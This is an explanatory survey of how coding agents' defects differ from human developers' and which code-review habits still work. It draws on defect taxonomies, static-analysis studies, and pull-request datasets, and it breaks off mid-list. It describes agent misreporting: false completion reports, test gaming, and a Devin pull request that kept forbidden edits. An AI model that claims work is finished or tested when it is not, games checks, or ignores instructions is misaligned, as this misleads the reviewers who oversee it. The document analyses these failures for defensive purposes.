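# How coding agents' failures differ from human developers' failures, and which review habits still work

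## Human bug taxonomies and what code review was built to catch

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product. Programmers have done this in an organised way since the 1970s. For about as long, researchers have sorted the errors that programmers make and counted the ones that a second reader catches. Nearly all of that research concerns code that people wrote. Changes now also come from coding agents, which are AI systems that read a code base, edit files, run commands and submit the result with little step-by-step direction.

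### From author to release

An author edits files in a separate copy of the project, called a branch, and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that others can review before anyone merges it into the project. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes a workflow in which team members called integrators inspect the request and ask for corrections. The author adds these as further commits (saved steps of work), and an integrator merges the change once it fits the requirements. Reviewers mostly read the diff, the line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes. Many projects also run automated tests at this point, which are small programs that call the new code and compare the result with an expected one. After the merge, the team builds and releases the software, and users run into any bugs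 that everyone else missed. When a developer later fixes a bug, the repaired lines can often be traced back to the change that introduced them, called the bug-inducing change.

A coding agent can do almost everything the author does in this chain. A developer describes a task in ordinary language. The agent searches the code, writes the edit, runs the tests, revises until they pass and writes the pull request description. The developer may not have read any of the result.

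A defect is a flaw in the code that makes it behave wrongly or makes it harder to maintain. A bug is a defect that makes the code behave wrongly. A process failure is a fault in how the author did or reported the work, such as violating an instruction or falsely claiming success, and it may leave no trace in the code.

### Sorting bugs by the fix, and errors by the person

The best-known scheme for classifying defects came from IBM. In *Orthogonal Defect Classification*, Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) had the programmer who corrected a defect record what the correction was and whether something in the original was missing or incorrect. They preferred this to asking programmers at what stage the defect was introduced, because they argued that the answers are opinions and vary greatly in accuracy. The resulting scheme had eight defect types. The one-line examples below are invented.

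| Type | What the fix involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A significant capability, a product interface or a global data structure; needs a formal design change | `customers[name] = record`, where two customers can share a name |
| Assignment | A few lines that set or initialise a value | `total = 1`, before a sum that should start at 0 |
| Interface | The way the code calls or passes data to another component | `resize(height, width)`, where `resize` expects the width first |
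| Checking | Validation of data before the program uses it | `average = total / count`, with no test for a count of zero |
| Timing/serialization | Management of shared or real-time resources | `balance = balance - amount`, which two processes run at once without a lock |
| Build/package/merge | Libraries, version control or the handling of changes | `parser==1.4`, in the dependency list of a program that needs 2.0 |
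| Documentation | Publications or maintenance notes | `timeout = 500  # seconds`, where the unit is milliseconds |
| Algorithm | A calculation or local data structure that the programmer can redo without a design change | `median = values[len(values) // 2]`, on a list that nobody sorted |

The sorting was meant to find the stage of work that had gone wrong. A function defect indicates a problem in high-level design, no matter how late it is found. In one troubled IBM component, function defects had grown to almost half of the total by the last test period, a sign that the team should review the design again before testing harder.

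Chillarege and colleagues also recorded triggers, the conditions that bring a defect to the surface. Boundary conditions (values at the edge of what the code allows for) triggered far more of the storage-corruption bugs in IBM's MVS operating system than timing did. Engineers commonly blamed timing, but it accounted for only 12.4% of them, so reading the code closely was more worthwhile than testing on more kinds of hardware. In a review, the trigger is whatever the reviewer was examining when the defect came to light, and some triggers call for more experience than others. One design review found no interface defects from checks against neighbouring products, which looked suspicious because the software interacted with so many of them. The reviewers turned out to lack experience across products, and the team held a second review.

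James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error* classified errors by how the person went wrong. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) explains that an error is a mistake if the plan was wrong, even if the person carried it out well, and a slip (an action went astray) or a lapse (usually, memory failed) if the plan was right but the execution failed. *Technical Dimensions of Programming Systems* (2023) gives a typo as an example of a slip, a misremembered method name as a lapse, and a badly designed algorithm as a mistake. According to *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts*, Reason further divided mistakes into rule-based ones, where someone applies a familiar plan to a situation it doesn't fit, and knowledge-based ones, where the person doesn't know enough to form a good plan.

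The IBM scheme and Reason's cut across each other. Take a line that sets the date on which a monthly subscription renews:

`renewal = start + timedelta(days=30)`

Suppose the customer should pay again on the same day of the next month, or on its last day if that month is too short. Someone who joins on 31 January 2026 should then pay on 28 February, but the line gives 2 March. Rewriting the calculation fixes this, so in the IBM scheme it is an algorithm defect. In Reason's scheme, it is a mistake if the programmer believed that "monthly" meant 30 days, and a lapse if they typed 30 as a stopgap and forgot to come back to it. Nobody can tell which it was from the line alone. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* similarly argues that errors of planning and memory leave few marks in a finished spreadsheet, so people who inspect only the spreadsheet will probably miss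 many of them.

The IBM scheme defines defect types by the fix, so it works for code from any author. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, mapped the warnings of automatic code checkers onto it, so that using a variable before it has a value counts as an assignment defect and an empty error handler as a checking defect. They left triggers out because their samples had never gone through reviews or staged tests, and they questioned whether frameworks built around human cognition can fully describe AI output. Reason's scheme is harder to transfer because it describes human attention and memory. Reviewers still rely on something like it when they take a typo as a sign of haste and infer that the author has probably slipped elsewhere in the file. It is far from clear that this inference works for an agent, which can spell everything correctly in a function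 built on a wrong plan.

### From inspections to pull requests

Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal inspection process at IBM that was the ancestor of today's code review. The recommended team had about four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who preferably came from an unrelated project. After an overview, the members studied the material alone. Then they met, and a reader went through it aloud. In a design inspection, the reader was usually the coder, who had to paraphrase the designer's work and cover every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others looked for errors and left the solutions for later. After the author fixed the errors, the moderator checked every fix. If the rework affected more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all the material again.

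Fagan scored inspections by their detection efficiency:

efficiency = (errors the inspection found ÷ errors in the product before the inspection) × 100

The total number of errors becomes known only later, from testing and use. For a COBOL program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, inspections found 38 errors per thousand lines and later work found another 8 per thousand, an efficiency of 82%. In a systems-programming case the figure was about two thirds. Inspected code also showed 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in walk-throughs, a looser kind of group reading. Coding productivity rose by 23%. Much of the gain came from finding errors early in the process, when they cost 10 to 100 times less to fix than they do late. These are a company's results from its own projects, and Fagan warned against treating them as representative.

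Fagan noticed that telling people to find errors does not make them find errors. Inspectors therefore studied ranked lists of the error types found in recent inspections, along with the clues that usually reveal each type. Such a list records the errors earlier authors made, so it helps as long as the next author, whether a person or an agent, makes similar ones.

Lighter, tool-based reviews have since replaced the formal meeting in most places, and studies of what reviewers find have made review look less effective at catching bugs. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined nine reviews at a software company and 23 by students, which found 388 and 371 defects respectively. About 75% of the defects made the code harder to understand or change without affecting what the software visibly did. With false alarms removed, the share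 was 77% at the company and 85% among the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, which analyzed more than 1,400 changes resulting from review in two open-source projects, found the same ratio of about 75 to 25 between maintainability and functional changes.

This doesn't contradict Fagan's 82%, because the two percentages measure different things. Fagan's is the share of existing errors that inspectors found. The later one is the share of reviewers' findings that concern maintainability, and it doesn't measure how many bugs they missed. The code was also at a different stage. The company's developers had already run a quick functional test before review, and the students had run unit tests, so some of the bugs were gone. Maintainability findings also matter. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same job, in which adding features took 28%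 longer and fixing errors 36% longer in the one with the poorer structure.

Programmers still hope code review will find bugs. For their 2013 paper *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird observed and interviewed 17 Microsoft developers and testers, classified 570 review comments, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing code among 44% of the programmers, but only 14% of the comments were about defects, while 29% were about improving code that already worked. Most of the defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Five of the 570 comments concerned security.

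Bacchelli and Bird attributed the gap to how well reviewers understand a change. Programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding than any other goal of review, and the second most common kind of comment asked for or gave an explanation. Of the respondents, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. This is consistent with a 2016 finding about human changes, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), that modules have more bugs after release when a larger share of their reviewers lack expertise in them.

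### How much a reviewer can read

Fagan's figures for systems code were 125 lines an hour for private preparation and 150 in the meeting, with no session longer than two hours. Later evidence suggests that reviewers can go somewhat faster. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, and adjusted for differences in developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, individual reviews found more than half of the defects.

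The most quoted limits on review size and speed come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change for ten months. CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, written by the vendor of the review tool, covers 2,500 of those reviews. It recommends reading 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, at no more than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. This advice is based on reviewers logging far fewer defects per thousand lines once a change passed 200 lines. Fatigue or haste could explain that drop, but so could large changes containing more routine code. Google's similar guidance, quoted in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023), is that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large.

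Experiments give the size limit only partial support. Di Biase and colleagues gave 14 participants one pull request that mixed two unrelated changes, and gave another 14 the same changes as two separate requests. The group with separate requests raised fewer false alarms and found about as many defects. Both groups had the same total amount of code to read.

Reviewers pay less attention to each file as changes grow. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file cut the odds of any given file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect compounds, ten more files cut the odds to about 40% of their starting value (0.913¹⁰). They also cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file on the list than in the last. However, files in pull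 requests of around ten files, rather than in the smallest ones, were the least likely to need a later bug fix, and files that received comments were no less likely to need one than the rest. Many comments are therefore poor evidence that a change is sound, but this doesn't show that comments are useless, because reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

Reviewers seem more likely to miss security bugs when a change touches more directories. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found this pattern in Chromium OS, where reviewers were also more likely to catch a vulnerability when they took longer or had reviewed the file before. General reviewing experience made no difference.

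### What review takes for granted

All of these habits rest on assumptions that were safe enough with human authors for nobody to spell them out.

Code review assumes that the author understands the change and can explain it. At Microsoft, reviewers went to talk to the author in person in 20% to 40% of cases. At Cisco, authors annotated their own changes before about 15% of reviews, and reviewers then found barely any defects. CMCrossroads gives two possible explanations: authors caught their own errors while retracing their steps, or the notes led reviewers to check only what the notes mentioned. A sample of 300 such reviews supported the first, since reviewers often disputed the notes. An agent can write similar notes in seconds, but it may not have retraced its steps to do so, and the developer who submits the change may know no more about it than the reviewer does.

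Writing code has also been slower than reading it. In the company that Mäntylä and Lassenius observed, a coding task took 10 to 150 hours and most review meetings lasted 30 to 90 minutes, though reviewers also read the code beforehand. At Fagan's rates, each inspector needs eight hours to prepare for a 1,000-line change and almost seven hours in meetings. That is tolerable when a colleague spent two weeks writing the change, but when an agent writes it in minutes, review becomes the bottleneck. The easiest way to speed up review is then to read faster than the evidence supports.

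Reviewers take much of what the author reports on trust. They always had some reason for caution: one developer at Microsoft complained that people describe one change and make many more, and Fagan had the moderator verify repairs instead of taking the author's word. With human authors, though, the usual problem was too little detail in the description. Describing agents' failures requires more precise terms. A false completion report is a statement that work is finished, tested or deployed when it is not. A constraint violation is an action that breaks a developer's explicit instruction. Test gaming, also called reward hacking, means making the checks pass without doing the task they were meant to check. One safeguard against it is to use held-out tests, which are hidden from whoever writes the code.

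A second reader helps only so far as their blind spots differ from the author's. Fagan's moderator came from another project, partly for objectivity, and a person who had both designed and coded a program could not fill both roles in its inspection. Suppose each of two checks misses 40% of bugs. If their misses are independent, 16% of bugs (0.4 × 0.4) get past both, but if the second check misses exactly what the first one missed, 40% get past and the second check adds nothing. Correlated errors, the mistakes that author and reviewer tend to share, become a pressing worry when an AI model reviews its own work or another model's.

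### New, more frequent or harder to see

An agent's failure can differ from a human developer's in three ways. It can be a new type with no human counterpart, which needs a new check. It can be a known type that occurs more often, which needs more of an existing check. Or it can be a known type that is harder to see because it lacks the usual warning signs, in which case the existing check may not catch it at all.

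In the earlier example, a subscription renews after 30 days. A person might write that line with no test and the comment "roughly a month, fix later". A reviewer would see the comment, ask about February and get an embarrassed answer. An agent might write the same line but add a neat description saying that the function handles months of different lengths correctly. Its test would pass because it starts from 15 April, and April has 30 days. The agent would also state in the pull request that all edge cases had been tested.

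Both versions contain the same algorithm defect, so the bug isn't new. We can't tell from one example whether agents write it more often than people do; that would take a count over comparable tasks. The bug is harder to see in the agent's version because signs of care replace the rough comment and missing test that would have made a reviewer stop. The claim about edge cases is a false completion report, which is a process failure separate from the bug. A held-out test that starts from 31 January would expose both.

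A failure has to meet a high standard to count as new. Suppose the agent had instead called a date function that does not exist. A misremembered method name is the standard example of a human lapse, so this error would not be new, even if it looked like a machine's. Or suppose the agent had changed an existing January test to expect 2 March, after the developer had told it to leave the tests alone. That would be test gaming and a constraint violation, but people under deadline have also been known to change a test to make it pass. In both cases it is more useful to ask how often the failure happens and whether anyone reading the diff would notice.

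## Defects found by comparing code from people and from AI

The largest comparisons of defects in human and AI code use static analysis, in which a tool inspects code without running it and gives a warning wherever the code matches a pattern on its list. These warnings are an imperfect measure of bugs. The tool warns about an unused variable even if the program works, but it misses a line that wrongly renews a monthly subscription after 30 days, because that line is valid code.

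### The same function from four authors

Cotroneo and colleagues collected 507,044 descriptions of Python and Java functions from open-source projects. For each description they had the function a person wrote and one version each from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model of April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They ran static analysers on all four and sorted the defect warnings by IBM's defect types. These are the shares of functions with at least one warning:

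| | Person | ChatGPT | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, defects | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Java, defects | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Python, security | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java, security | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |

Some models' code had a higher defect rate than human code, and some had a lower one. All the models' code had a higher rate of security problems than human code, though Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was only barely higher in Python.

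The types of warning differed more than the totals. In human Python code, 47% of the defect warnings were for accessing the internal parts of a class from outside it. The most common warning in the models' Python code was for unused function arguments. In Java, people wrote code with too many branches, and the models left debugging output in place.

Some of this probably reflects the study's set-up rather than whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A function that uses the internals of its own class can look as if it is accessing them from outside once someone has extracted it from that class. A model that receives a list of parameters, but not the code that will call the function, may be unable to determine what one of them is for. A coding agent could look that up in the project. The 2025 figures are therefore weak evidence about today's agents. They also don't show how many of the functions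 worked, because nobody ran them.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, extended the comparison to C, for a total of 787,562 functions, using mostly the same models. They also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 tasks. Its code drew 933 defect warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions. The older models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, but in Python and Java, Opus 4.8's were nearly as long as the human ones.

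Opus 4.8's code still had security warnings more often than people's code, with at least one warning on 30.2% of the tasks against 22.7%. Most of the difference came from Python (28.0% against 15.5%), and in Java it was not statistically significant. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because Improta and colleagues picked tasks on which at least two of the older models had shown the same kind of problem. If Opus 4.8 tends to make some of the same mistakes as those models, this selection makes it look worse than it would on average. It also worked from a single description, with no project to search and no tests to run, so the results are evidence about a recent model rather than an agent.

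### AI-written changes in real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 302,579 commits from 6,299 real GitHub projects. Each commit named an AI assistant as author or co-author. They analysed the files before and after each commit and counted the new warnings on the lines it had changed.

This gave 484,366 issues, although about 91% of the commits introduced none. Code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, made up 89.3%. The most common smell was an error handler that catches every kind of error, including unexpected ones. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%.

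More than four fifths of the correctness issues were references to something that doesn't exist. In Firecrawl, for example, the agent Devin added a call that passed `cache` inside a function where that name wasn't defined. The code would crash whenever that line ran, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. The 28,931 correctness issues were concentrated in just 1,650 commits, an average of about 18 each. An ordinary static analyser finds an undefined name in seconds, so teams can catch these errors without a new kind of review if they run one before merging and act on the result.

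The same AI commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 fixed, 432,748 introduced), but they introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. The share was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most issues either early or not at all, though an issue also counted as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file. Developers often use AI without leaving a trace, which makes it hard to build a reliable human-only sample. The study therefore had no human comparison, so we can't tell from it whether 22.7% is better or worse than the share for human code.

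*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,816 files whose comments credited an AI tool, usually a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, with 36,467 other files from the same projects, in the same language and of similar length where possible. A code analyser reported almost the same density of errors in both groups, 0.840 per 1,000 lines for AI and 0.846 for people. High-risk security alerts were about twice as common in the AI files, at 0.934 per 1,000 lines against 0.464. Some of the "human" files probably contain unlabelled AI code, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

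Two quite different study designs, one using matched files and the other matched tasks, show that AI code has about as many ordinary defects as human code but more security warnings. The first measures this per line and the second per task, and the choice of unit matters a good deal.

### Per change, per line or per task

The most widely repeated figure, that AI code has 1.7 times as many problems as human code, comes from CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025). CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request, compared with 6.45 for the others. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group, and readability issues were more than three times as common.

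The company has a commercial interest in this result. It used its own classification of issues, and it assumed that requests without signs of AI were human. It also counted issues per pull request, whatever the length of the request. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the AI requests averaged 200 lines and the human ones 100, and that people needed two requests to finish a task that AI finished in one:

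| Issues | AI co-authored | Human | Who looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pull request | 10.8 | 6.5 | AI |
| Per 1,000 lines | 54 | 65 | People |
| Per finished task | 10.8 | 12.9 | People |

The issue counts are the same in every row. Once the AI pull requests are more than about 1.7 times as long as the human ones, they have fewer issues per line.

In the Java part of the function comparison, whether ChatGPT or people did better depends on the measure. ChatGPT's code had fewer defect warnings per function, 0.73 against 0.91 for human code, but its functions were also shorter, averaging 8.95 lines against 14.09. Per 1,000 lines, ChatGPT's code had more warnings, about 81 against 65. The share of functions with at least one warning was nearly the same for both.

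Which denominator to use depends on the question. Issues per pull request measure how much a reviewer faces in one sitting. Issues per line allow comparison between changes of different sizes, but they make wordy code look better, since an author can halve the rate by using twice as many lines to do the same thing. Issues per task are closest to what a team wants to know, which is how many defects come with a given piece of finished work. But someone has to confirm that the human and AI versions both finish the task, which static analysis can't do.

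The size of the change also explains much of the apparent difference between agents. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) analysed 1,210 merged bug fixes that five agents wrote for Python projects. The average number of new issues per pull request ranged from 0.5 for OpenAI Codex to 8.3 for Cursor, but a single pull request had 233 of Cursor's 331 issues, and without it Cursor's average would drop to 2.5. After dividing by the number of lines changed, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between agents, although Cursor's median stayed somewhat higher. The sample included only 40 pull requests from Cursor and 15 from Claude Code, so the study could easily have missed real differences. It is a good reason to distrust rankings of agents, but it doesn't show that all agents are equally likely to introduce issues.

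### Breaking changes

A breaking change alters a public part of a program in a way that can make other code fail, for instance by renaming a function that other projects call. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for breaking changes in Python projects from AIDev, the public collection of agent pull requests that Cynthia and colleagues also used. They started with 7,191 agent and 1,402 human pull requests and kept only the kinds of task that affect a program's structure, which left 4,798 from agents and 1,026 from humans. Their tool compared the code before and after each file change and searched for 17 patterns, such as a removed function.

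Agents did better overall. The tool found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of their file changes and 7.40% of people's, or in 11.3% of agent requests and 21.2% of human ones. The picture by type of task is different:

| Share of file changes with a potential break | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
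| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The overall advantage is hard to interpret because the two groups were doing different work. The human requests had about 36 file changes each, and the agents' had about five. People may also break an interface on purpose, such as when a maintainer plans a new major version, and the tool cannot detect this. It also doesn't check whether anyone uses the affected function.

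The refactoring result is more worrying because refactoring is meant to rearrange code without changing what it does, so a break there is much more likely to be an accident. Reviewers who relax when a request says "refactor, no functional changes" should probably stop doing so for agents, and first check whether any public name or parameter has changed. Tools that compare two full versions of a Python package can already list such changes.

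### Security weaknesses by type

AI code has more of some security weaknesses than human code and fewer of others. The next table shows how many warnings Improta and colleagues found. In each row, all four code authors had the same functions to write. The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and the newer gpt-oss-20B for C.

| Weakness | Person | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
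|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: system commands built from text an outsider may control (command injection) | 2,243 | 13,419 | 10,908 | 7,318 |
| Python: XML files that can make the program fetch other files | 267 | 4,587 | 6,372 | 3,521 |
| Python: no check for unusual conditions | 13,157 | 1,539 | 528 | 8,214 |
| Java: sensitive information in log files | 3,736 | 6,915 | 30,031 | 9,271 |
| C: writing past the end of a block of memory (buffer overflow) | 29,164 | 22,454 | 16,786 | 14,231 |
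| C: operations that go wrong if their timing overlaps (race conditions) | 3,089 | 5,231 | 6,593 | 3,739 |

Command injection deserves the most attention, because the newer model had the same weakness. On 200 Python tasks, Opus 4.8's code triggered 26 command-injection warnings, compared with eight for code written by people. It also triggered 18 race-condition warnings in C, compared with nine for people's code, but was close to the human level on memory errors. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GitHub Copilot wrote a line that passed a fixed command to the system shell. Nobody could exploit the line as written, but it would have become dangerous if someone had added user input to the command. A developer later removed the use of the shell.

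The older models appear to do better than people on buffer overflows in C only when warnings are counted per function. Human C functions averaged 26 lines, and the models' averaged between seven and 15. Per 1,000 lines, people had about 3.9 overflow warnings, Qwen2.5-Coder 4.1, the OpenAI model 5.5 and DeepSeek-Coder 8.5. If the models' shorter functions did everything required, the models did avoid some overflows. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models often left out error handling and edge cases instead, but this can't be settled without tests.

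Results vary by language, even within web development. Mao and colleagues found 4.02 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines in AI-written JavaScript and 1.14 in human-written JavaScript. In TypeScript, a closely related language, AI code had fewer alerts than human code, 0.08 compared with 0.79. Any single multiplier for how insecure AI code is compared with human code will therefore be wrong for most projects.

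Both people and AI leak credentials in code. In Mao and colleagues' files, people left more passwords (1.02 per 10,000 lines, against 0.70 for AI), and AI left more access keys and tokens (0.19 against 0.10). For their 2026 poster *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala had two AI models inspect 4,022 agent pull requests that touched sensitive files, such as build settings and shell scripts. They confirmed 74 genuine credentials and traced 67.6% of them to people, even though the pull requests were agents' work. Human reviewers and security bots had flagged only 14 of the 74. A scanner that blocks credentials before anyone can commit them would help with leaks from both people and AI.

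Of the 8,701 security smells reported in the poster, 82.3% concerned the supply chain, meaning the outside code a project depends on. In most of these cases, the agent's change installed a package without specifying its version, so the project would run whatever the publisher released next.

### Invented package names

AI-written code sometimes imports packages that don't exist. A language model writes code by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation, and it can do this without looking anything up. If a program has to read invoices, the model may import a package called `invoicereader` because the name resembles many real ones. This usually does little harm, because the installation fails and the developer or agent tries something else. But public registries generally let anyone claim an unused name, so an attacker who notices that a model keeps suggesting the same missing package can publish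 malware under that name. The next developer or agent who tries to install the package will then install the malware.

Invented package names are among the coding agent failures that come closest to having no human counterpart, but people misremember names too, and attackers have long registered misspellings of popular packages. An invented name is harder to spot than a misspelling because it can look perfectly normal, even to an attentive reader. It is also easier to exploit on a large scale, since a popular model could give the same false name to a great many developers, while one person's slip tends to stay with that person.

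How often models invent packages is difficult to judge from broad comparisons of code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), which covers 126 studies up to June 2026, attributes a substantial share of the most commonly reported bugs to hallucination, in which a model makes up things such as functions, attributes and packages. Cotroneo and colleagues excluded failed imports because they had only isolated functions and no projects in which to install the packages. CodeRabbit reported no category of issue that was unique to AI.

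Agents should leave fewer invented package names in finished code than a plain chatbot does, because they can run the installation and see it fail. But this catches only the harmless names, which nobody has registered. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the package installs without an error, and the tests may well pass.

Checking that a package exists isn't enough to show it is safe. A safer check compares each new dependency with a list of packages the team has approved. If a package isn't on the list, a person looks at who published it, how old it is and whether other projects use it. Pinning the version protects against a later malicious update, but not if the first version was malicious. The check also has to run before the agent's install command, because the package's code may already have run on the developer's machine by the time a reviewer sees the new name in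 the diff.

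## Evidence from pull requests, before and after merging

Unlike static analysis, the history of a pull request shows whether a maintainer (someone who decides what goes into a project) merged the code, who revised it beforehand, and whether anyone had to repair it later. Much of the research on agents' pull requests draws on a single dataset, so several studies that look independent share its weaknesses.

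### How AIDev identifies an agent's work

The AIDev dataset covers pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to 1 August 2025. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) counts 932,791 of them, from 116,211 repositories. OpenAI Codex opened 87% of these requests. The dataset has only 6,618 human pull requests for comparison.

GitHub doesn't record whether a person or an AI system wrote a line, so AIDev relies on the traces each agent leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor start their branch names with `codex/`, `copilot/` and `cursor/`. Devin opens requests from its own bot account. Claude Code adds a line to the description crediting Claude as co-author. These traces show that an agent took part, but not how much of the code it wrote, since a developer may have added commits to the agent's branch. As in the static-analysis comparisons, the human group probably includes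 some unlabelled AI code.

Rahman and colleagues inspected 325 merged agent pull requests to find out how much this matters. The agent made every substantive code change in 67.1% of them, both the agent and a person made substantive changes in 21.8%, and a person made all the substantive changes in 6.2%. The history was unclear in the remaining 4.9%. The labels are therefore good enough for comparing groups, but they are weaker evidence of what an agent does when left alone, because a request still counts as the agent's if a developer repaired the code before the merge.

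Most studies also keep only popular projects, usually those with at least 100 or 500 stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark). For *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) collected their own sample of about 112,000 requests from June to August 2025 without such a filter. In that sample, 75% of Codex's requests went to repositories with no stars, and only 2.4% to those with 100 or more. For people, the shares were 41% and 25%. Findings from popular projects may hold for teams with established review, but they don't cover most of what agents do on GitHub.

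### Why maintainers reject agent changes

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) checked by hand whether agents' rejected pull requests were failures. They took closed agent requests in AIDev from projects with at least 500 stars, dropped those that only bots had reviewed, and sampled 353 rejected and 364 merged ones. Two people independently read the comments, test results and commits of each.

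A rejection counted as an agent failure only if there was a visible technical sign of it, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. That applied to 35.7% of the rejections. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons: the request was a duplicate, a newer change had replaced it, work on it had stopped, or someone had opened it only as a trial. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason, often because a maintainer had closed the request without comment.

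Comparing agents by their rejection rates can therefore be badly misleading. In the next table, the first row covers all the closed pull requests that Peralta and colleagues kept, and the next three come from their sample. The last two rows are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the rejection rate by the sample shares.

| | Devin | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that maintainers rejected | 46% | 29% |
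| Rejections with a clear agent failure | 24% | 48% |
| Rejections for workflow reasons | 45% | 17% |
| Rejections with no visible reason | 31% | 35% |
| Clear failures, as a share of all requests | 11% | 14% |
| The same, if every unexplained rejection was also a failure | 25% | 24% |

Devin's rejection rate is more than one and a half times Codex's, but their estimated failure rates are about the same. Part of the reason may be that people use the two products differently. Codex normally opens a pull request only after a developer has looked at the result, so a bad attempt may never become a pull request. Devin takes on whole tasks and opens pull requests from its own account.

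Other studies of rejected pull requests also find both technical and organisational causes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study by Alam and colleagues of unmerged bug fixes that involved agents. The most common causes were failing tests and another request that had already solved the problem. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites a study by Ehsani and colleagues of 33,000 agent requests, in which the unmerged ones changed more code and failed automated build and test checks more often. That fits the older advice to keep changes small, although the larger requests may also have involved harder tasks.

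Merging is not a reliable sign of success either. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback loop in 79.1% of the 364 merged requests, meaning that the agent made no requested revisions and no reviewer added commits. Reviewers intervened in 15.4%, usually over missing tests, build settings or project conventions rather than the core of the change. The agents again differed sharply, as reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of 49 Copilot requests and one of 167 from Codex.

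Some of the code in the 79.1% probably had no review on GitHub, so the figure can't be read as the share that a reviewer examined and found flawless. The filter for human review removed none of the 2,834 merged Codex requests, so it seems to have excluded requests that only bots had reviewed but kept those that nobody had reviewed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another analysis of agent requests in which 61.4% had no recorded human review. Some developers will have checked the code in the agent's own interface before opening the request, and GitHub has no record of that.

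A successful merge can also hide a process failure. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes a pull request from Devin to a Python project called instructor. Devin had changed a file, and the maintainer wrote, "Don't edit this file at all". Devin's next revision still contained some of the edits, so the maintainer had to ask again. The maintainer merged the request once Devin had undone them. It therefore counts as a success in merge rates, and only the discussion shows that Devin did not fully follow the instruction the first time.

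More fundamentally, rejection is a poor measure of defects because it covers only problems that someone noticed before merging. Finding out whether agents leave more bugs behind than human developers do requires examining the merged code.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

The usual way to find bug-inducing changes in a project's history is an algorithm called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It starts from a later fix and works backwards:

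1. Find commits that fix bugs, usually by searching the commit messages for words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash".
2. Compare the code just before and just after each fix, and list the lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, use `git blame`, a command that reports which commit last touched a line.
4. Mark that commit as bug-inducing, and look up the pull request it came from.

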